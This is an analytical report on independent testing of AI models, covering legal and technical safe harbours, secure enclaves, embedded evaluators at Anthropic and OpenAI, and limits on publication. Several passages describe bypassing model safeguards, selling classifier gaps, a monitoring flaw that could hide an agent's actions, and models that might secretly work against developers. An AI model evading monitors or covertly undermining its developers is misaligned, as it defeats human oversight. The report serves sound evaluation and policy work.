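Perlmutter's reasoning about suspensions is persuasive. Midjourney could close the artist's account because it runs the service, and no copyright exemption would have reopened it. An exemption might still have reassured researchers who feared a lawsuit, and they can ask for one again in the next round, due in 2027. But if she was right about the main obstacle, the technical safe harbour matters more to most researchers than the legal one, and companies find it harder to give.

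### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt. Customers who adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim against her. HackerOne has offered a similar framework for ordinary software since 2022.

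HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance for customers and researchers, says that the AI version covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as well as unintended outputs. The guidance borrows the Justice Department's definition of good faith. Unlike the policies that Longpre and colleagues criticised, it says that an organisation should not decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, the guidance says they should look to best practices and standards. That is better than letting the organisation decide alone, but AI testing has few settled practices, and the guidance names nobody to decide what the standards require.

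The framework is mainly a legal safe harbour. The announced commitments don't include keeping accounts open, although the exemptions from terms of service may make some suspensions harder to justify. The framework also applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model could authorise tests of its chatbot, but the developer could still suspend the account through which the requests arrive. An adopter also couldn't authorise an agent to enter outside systems such as Hugging Face's.

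New HackerOne programmes get the older safe harbour by default, but customers have to switch on the AI version and can then turn it off only through HackerOne's staff. Customers that adopt it get a badge that researchers can see. The launch announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any adopters. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their research programmes. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication.

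### External evaluators under the European code

The European Union's code of practice relies on developers to appoint evaluators. Its chapter on safety and security is voluntary and applies only to the most capable models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would concern about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must ensure that independent external evaluators test their models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions, which apply when a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or when it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. An evaluator appointed by the company has little need of a safe harbour against it. The requirement doesn't protect researchers whom nobody has appointed,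 and they are the ones who might test something the company would rather leave alone.

### What an attacker could gain

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not enable malicious use, because anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses the protection. This is nearly right about the legal promise not to sue. The seller of the 20 gaps breaks the duty of disclosure and can't claim protection once the developer finds out. If the developer never finds out, it would not have sued him even without a safe harbour. A foreign intelligence officer doesn't worry about being sued in California, so the promise makes no difference to him.

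A safe harbour would help hostile actors in some cases. Someone who finds twenty gaps, reports ten and sells the rest could show a court a record of disclosure, and the developer would have to prove the sale. A clear waiver would also rule out some lawsuits that a developer might have won on thin evidence. These gains seem small compared with the research that the waiver would protect.

Publishing flaws can help attackers. Anthropic found that one group of criminals appeared to have scraped bug bounty reports for information about the companies they meant to attack. The 90-day period before publication gives a company time to repair a flaw, but if the company misses the deadline, criminals can read a description of a flaw that is still open. Publication also pushes companies to make repairs, so the better remedy is a short extension for companies that can show progress.

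The argument is weakest for the technical promise. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open because its owner says she is a researcher, a hostile actor can gain time by making the same claim. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even a correct decision from a 30-day appeals process would come long after such a theft.

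### Suspending first and judging quickly

The 2024 proposal lets a developer suspend a researcher even if she registered her plan and appears to be following it. A suspension can protect other people while the developer checks the facts. The proposal promises only fair treatment after a suspension, which makes it less generous than the name "safe harbour" suggests but easier for a developer to accept.

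The speed of review then matters a great deal. In an invented example, a developer flags 100 accounts whose owners all say they are researchers, and five of them are hostile. If it suspends all 100 and decides each case in two days, the 95 real researchers lose 190 days of work between them. If each case takes 30 days, they lose 2,850. The suspension stops the five hostile users equally soon either way, so the extra 28 days add no protection. Leaving every account open during a two-day review would spare the researchers any loss, but it would give the hostile users 48 hours, and the ShinyHunters affiliate needed three.

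For requests that could do serious harm, a short suspension with a firm deadline seems the best choice. For research on bias or copyright, where a few more days of testing can't do much harm, the developer should leave the account open. The developer could also block only the disputed subject, so that a researcher who lost access to virology could carry on with her other work.

Judging outsiders' research quickly after the event requires staff. *Bug Bounties in the Mythos Era*, by the security company Sophos, reports that the company's public bounty has received 7,091 submissions since December 2017 and paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities, or about five submissions for every one rewarded. Unpaid submissions are not necessarily dishonest, but staff still have to read them. A dispute about good faith would usually take longer to review than a bug report, because the reviewer has to study the tester's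 conduct as well as the flaw.

### The extortionist who claimed bug bounties

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate said he had collected HackerOne bounties from two of his extortion victims, so he seems to have profited from both extortion and vulnerability reports. Anthropic doesn't name the companies or say that it confirmed the payments, and he may have been boasting. But the claim is plausible, because a company that receives a useful report has no obvious reason to investigate the sender.

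Published rules deal with this case fairly easily once the facts are known. HackerOne's guidance, like the Justice Department's policy, excludes extortion. It applies the safe harbour to each "particular instance" of research, not to the researcher, so an honest report would not protect a separate theft. A researcher who reported and exploited the same flaw never had the protection, because he had not accessed the system solely to test or repair it.

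The difficulty comes earlier, when each company has a valid report and doesn't yet know about the theft. As far as anyone on the platform could tell, he had met the duty of prompt disclosure. A paid report could give him an innocent explanation for traces that the company later found in its logs, although the safe harbour gave him no new means of breaking in. Companies can limit this by asking testers for the times and accounts they used and comparing them with the logs. He would then have to explain any access he had left out of the report.

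A bounty payment is therefore evidence of skill but not of character. Bounties are still useful because they give skilled people a lawful way to earn money, but the $7,000 this person claimed was evidently not enough to make him choose it.

### Approval before testing

Many companies prefer to approve testers before they start. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of outside red teamers, commissions the work and chooses who does it. CyberScoop reports that some members may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI's private bounty campaigns also require an application. These arrangements suit a company that knows what it wants to test, but a researcher who suspects a flaw has to persuade the company to let her investigate it.

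Prior approval has a clear advantage over a safe harbour when the developer has something to withhold, such as a model without safeguards. Refusing an applicant stops her from getting the model. A safe harbour would be a poor way to distribute it, because giving it to the wrong person may do harm that no later judgement can repair.

When anyone can buy a product, a hostile actor can open an account and start probing it without applying for permission. A rule that requires approval therefore delays the people who obey it and hardly affects him. Longpre and colleagues describe a resulting mismatch in which honest researchers hesitate to look for flaws that malicious users are already exploiting.

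Requiring advance notice but not approval would avoid much of that delay. The evaluator would register her 500 prompts and start at once, and the developer could object only on published grounds, such as a risk to other users. IBM has a milder version of this in its safe harbour for security research, where it tells researchers to ask before doing anything they think may be inconsistent with its standard. Notice would give the developer a plan to compare with the traffic, though it would not reveal who was honest. Someone who works alone could submit a plan without finding an institution to vouch for her.

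## Secure settings and embedded evaluators

A developer that needs something dangerous tested, such as a model without safeguards, can limit what evaluators could take away, so that security doesn't depend entirely on choosing the right people. It might have them work on a laptop that stays in the building, or in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that runs only agreed code and releases only agreed results. These restrictions are somewhat inconvenient for honest evaluators, but they greatly reduce what a hostile one could gain.

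A secure setting can also let a developer admit many people it would otherwise have to refuse. The developer should admit an applicant only if *q*, the chance that the applicant is hostile, is no higher than *E*/(*A* + *E*), where *A* is the harm from a false admission and *E* is the harm from a false exclusion. Credentials and monitoring help the developer estimate *q*, while a secure setting reduces *A*. If *A* falls from 99 to 9 times *E*, the limit on *q* rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The gain is smaller if the restrictions make the evaluation less useful. If they halve its value, turning away an honest evaluator does half as much harm, and the limit rises only to 1 in 19.

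### RUSI's framework

Hurel and colleagues designed their matrix of access and risk as one part of a framework for such arrangements. They drew on contributions from 39 experts, including evaluators, red teamers, cybersecurity specialists and people from leading developers, who took part in three online workshops between October and December 2025 or in separate consultations. Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in how much access evaluators get, but the paper argues that poorly understood risks lead developers to restrict access and leave evaluators without the information they need.

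The framework has seven categories of risk. It treats an eighth, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others. The table pairs each category with some of the paper's recommended controls.

| Risk | What happens | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | Enclaves, a ban on exports, session logs, staff screening |
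| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access only to what the test needs, review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden flaw | No separate entry |
| Safety bypass | Someone defeats the safeguards | Time limits on red teaming, agreed rules for disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Secure handling, a duty to report incidents |
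| Credential compromise | A thief uses an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys, a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the evaluation | Credentials that expire automatically, checks when the work ends |

The missing entry is odd, because the paper rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which the paper lists under safety bypass.

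An honest evaluator can cause the last three problems in the table without meaning to. The matrix rates accidental exposure as a high risk for anyone who can read a model's internals, its training data or the results of earlier evaluations. Thieves also have good reason to target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake.

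METR already had fairly strict controls. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) says that most services accept logins only from approved devices and that researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to use. The second rule limits the damage if someone takes over a researcher's account. Vetting researchers would not limit that damage, since the account's owner may be entirely honest.

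Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting staff as well as using secure settings, with developers and evaluators sharing responsibility for the screening. They also want contracts to require evaluators to report any dual-use ability within a fixed number of hours of discovering it. Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls.

The paper ends with three recommendations. Developers, evaluators and policymakers should agree on terms for levels of access, perhaps the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. They should develop shared practices for granting, securing and ending access, under which evaluators request only the access a test needs. They should also collect data on real incidents and use it to revise the matrix. The paper's own inconsistency shows the need for common terms. It counts six types of access in its summary and seven in the chapter on the matrix,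 while the matrix has eight rows.

Data on real incidents would help even more. Of the paper's main examples, only the leak of Meta's LLaMA model began with outside researchers who had received a model to study. Either evaluators rarely cause such losses or few of them have had enough access to do so, and the ratings don't show which. The paper also leaves "sufficient access" undefined, the point developers and evaluators argue about most.

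### What each side has to hide

Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to define the resulting problem. *P* is the information one side wants to hide, and *R* is the information the other side needs from it. There is a privacy problem if *P* and *R* overlap, and the problem is mutual if they overlap whichever side is hiding information.

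Developers want to hide a model's weights, its architecture (how its parts fit together), its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators need some of the same information. For example, GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in a specialised drawing language. That would be less impressive if its training data contained many similar drawings, and an evaluator can't check this without access to the data.

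Evaluators hide their questions mainly to stop developers from training models on them. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, could also be dangerous if they leaked. The scoring method can be worth hiding too. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the car behaved. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

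Developers want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed bounds and protect what they learn. The easiest way to get it is to watch evaluators work, but this reveals the questions evaluators are asking, which developers don't need to know.

Evaluators usually send their questions through an API on the developer's servers. The developer could record every question, and evaluators have to trust any promise that it won't. For that reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure evaluation protect only the developer. One would require the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact about a model without revealing the model, but still assume that the developer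 can see the whole audit.

### One evaluation in a secure enclave

An enclave could protect both sides. Suppose an evaluator has 500 private prompts and wants to test the biology classifier on an unreleased model. The evaluation might go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will load the model and classifier, submit the prompts, mark the answers and report the results. Each side reads the code, which contains neither side's secrets.
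2. The developer starts the program in an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is attestation, or proof of which code is running. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.
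4. The developer sends the model and classifier in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with her prompts. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and erases everything else.

If the developer had altered the program to copy the prompts, the fingerprints wouldn't match and the evaluator would withhold her prompts. The developer is also assured that she stayed within bounds, because it approved the only program that ran.

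The agreed results determine what a hostile evaluator could take. A single score between 0 and 500 carries at most about nine bits of information, far too little to hold a model or the instructions for a toxin. If 20 prompts get past the classifier, the enclave could send those prompts to the developer and report only the number to the evaluator. The developer could then repair the classifier, while a seller of such prompts would know that 20 on his list worked but not which ones. An honest evaluator would have to reveal 20 of her private prompts to the developer and could not study the failures herself.

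A seller could still learn more by repeating the test. If he left out one prompt and the count fell from 20 to 19, he would know that prompt was a gap. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit the number of runs or add a small random error to each count, and either would make an honest evaluator's results less informative. The enclave also gives no protection once the model is on general sale, because the seller can open an account and read the answers directly.

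Attestation proves which program ran, but the developer could still load a safer model than the one it intends to sell. The enclave could also report a fingerprint of the model, but this helps only if there is proof that the public service uses the same model. Hurel and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. Both sides also have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

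Bucknall and colleagues describe one proof of concept that Trask and co-authors published in 2024. It ran a benchmark in an enclave and kept the weights hidden, but the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which many developers would consider unacceptable. It handled nothing more complicated than benchmarking, and Bucknall and colleagues give no figure for what it cost to run. The technology was still a subject for research in 2026, when Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, listed secure access for independent third parties among their research priorities.

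### Tests that don't fit in an enclave

An enclave suits a test whose steps and results the two sides can agree on beforehand, but much evaluation doesn't allow this. A human red teamer reads each answer before deciding what to try next, so she has to see the answers. Participants in a human uplift study have to receive the model's help in order to use it. A researcher who examines a model's internals often doesn't know which result will matter until she sees it, so she can't specify in advance what the enclave should release.

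Enclaves suit some tests of AI agents but not others. An enclave can contain simulated targets, and the intrusion at Hugging Face is a good reason to seal the environment. But a test that depends on live websites or other outside services can't run in an enclave.

Some of the most important questions are about the developer as well as the model. An evaluator would have to read internal documents and talk to people to learn whether staff follow up on alerts, whether the company trained the model the way it claims, or how many employees can switch off a safeguard.

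### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can do this work because they have almost as much access as employees. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

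A laptop that stays under the developer's control can prevent anyone from taking the weights, which are far too large to memorise. But someone could still remember an idea for a better architecture, which might fit in two sentences. This is probably why Anthropic excludes architecture, although Bucknall and colleagues note that such details help evaluators work out why a model behaves as it does. A list of 20 gaps in a classifier is also short enough to remember, and evaluators have to see some of them to do their job.

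Embedding therefore depends more on trusting particular people than an enclave does. Keeping the group small reduces the risk. If we assume that each person independently has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their access, the chance that this happens to at least one of the six in a year is about 3 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for a team of 75. But a person with this much access could do serious damage, so 3 per cent might still be too high for a developer that didn't know the organisation well. METR had worked with Anthropic before. Its list of publications includes a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, in which a METR staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

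METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest level and has been reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they cannot own its shares or take its funding.

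Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work, but banks don't choose their inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR, negotiated the terms, and could presumably have decided against embedded evaluators.

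### OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood

OpenAI had tried a more restricted version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on its devices, which "never left the premises".

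They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was expanding the system during the pilot, and they assessed it only as it stood on or before 21 July.

The pilot shows that two outsiders can find serious flaws in three weeks under close supervision. It is weaker evidence about independence, because OpenAI had good reason to want these flaws found. Their discovery made its systems safer, and the public learned few of the details because the researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the researchers said full public transparency was never the pilot's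 aim.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that he received no details and nothing in writing.

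Korbak believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

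OpenAI's account is quite different. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it would not discuss individual cases further. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

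Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but without more information nobody can check the claim of a more serious breach. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain a security failure to investigators could easily share more than a policy allows, and managers who already found him troublesome might treat the mistake more harshly.

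Much of the damage to embedded evaluation occurs regardless of who is right. Other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside evaluators, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest response is to say less. A developer could reduce this fear by publishing a short list of subjects that staff may not discuss and letting them discuss everything else. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by encouraging employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

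### OpenAI's four assessors

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI still signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. But the terms were narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the main restrictions on the assessors. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother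 Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer, but most of these points come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

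The blogger thezvi judges the programme fairly in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes it because it has credible partners and OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. Apollo's assessment shows why the programme is worth having. Six people would spend four months inside OpenAI, using unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

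### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator may have excellent access and still be unable to tell anyone what she found. The terms vary considerably, even within one company.

| Arrangement | Control over publication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest level, including SecureBio | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic's two higher levels, including METR | The evaluator doesn't need approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
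| OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Readers benefit greatly when evaluators have the right to disclose that a report was redacted. Suppose 40 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and the developer removes half of those findings. If the evaluators must keep quiet about redactions, 80 of the published reports will appear to show no serious problem, and 20 of those will be misleading. If they can say that something was removed, only the 60 evaluations that found no serious problem will appear that way. Redactions often have innocent reasons, so a disclosed one wouldn't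 prove that the developer was hiding a problem, but readers would know which reports to ask about.

Before publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report, so it could compare them. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, who works there, listed the kinds of material METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this, but METR is easier to trust than the company under review.

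Less generous terms were still in use in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Legal staff can check for trade secrets, but the reason for requiring communications staff to approve an independent finding is less clear.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, and Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an employee's warning about a practice that left no written record might never reach the public.

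### Watching evaluators and their independence

Developers have a legitimate reason to monitor people who handle their most valuable secrets, but critics can reasonably object that an evaluator won't be independent if the company she is evaluating monitors her. The strength of this objection depends on what the company monitors.

Controls on equipment do little harm to an evaluator's work. She can reach an unwelcome conclusion on a company laptop as easily as on her own, as long as the company doesn't read her notes. A check on large outgoing files would catch someone stealing model weights and would hardly ever affect someone writing a report.

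Supervised conversations are much more harmful, because employees may have to describe failures by their own managers. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to risk that. Von Arx says interviews "help you find your blind spots", and an approved list may leave out the people who know about those blind spots. METR's October proposal that developers allow private staff interviews would deal with this problem, though the developer would have to trust the evaluators to respect the limits on what they may discuss.

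It can be useful for a developer to watch an evaluator's tests. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, about an early evaluation by METR (then called ARC), that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. But a developer that knows the approach can also prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers instead give evaluators more access and information, so that evaluators can get help without revealing their methods. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering things the developer already knows, but that seems acceptable in exchange for results that people can believe.

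The developer would still need a way to investigate a leak. A neutral third party could keep the full record of an evaluator's work and open the relevant part only if there was evidence that she had broken the rules. This adapts a proposal by Bucknall and colleagues for an intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They warn that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy. The intermediary would also be another target for thieves, because it would hold both sides' secrets.
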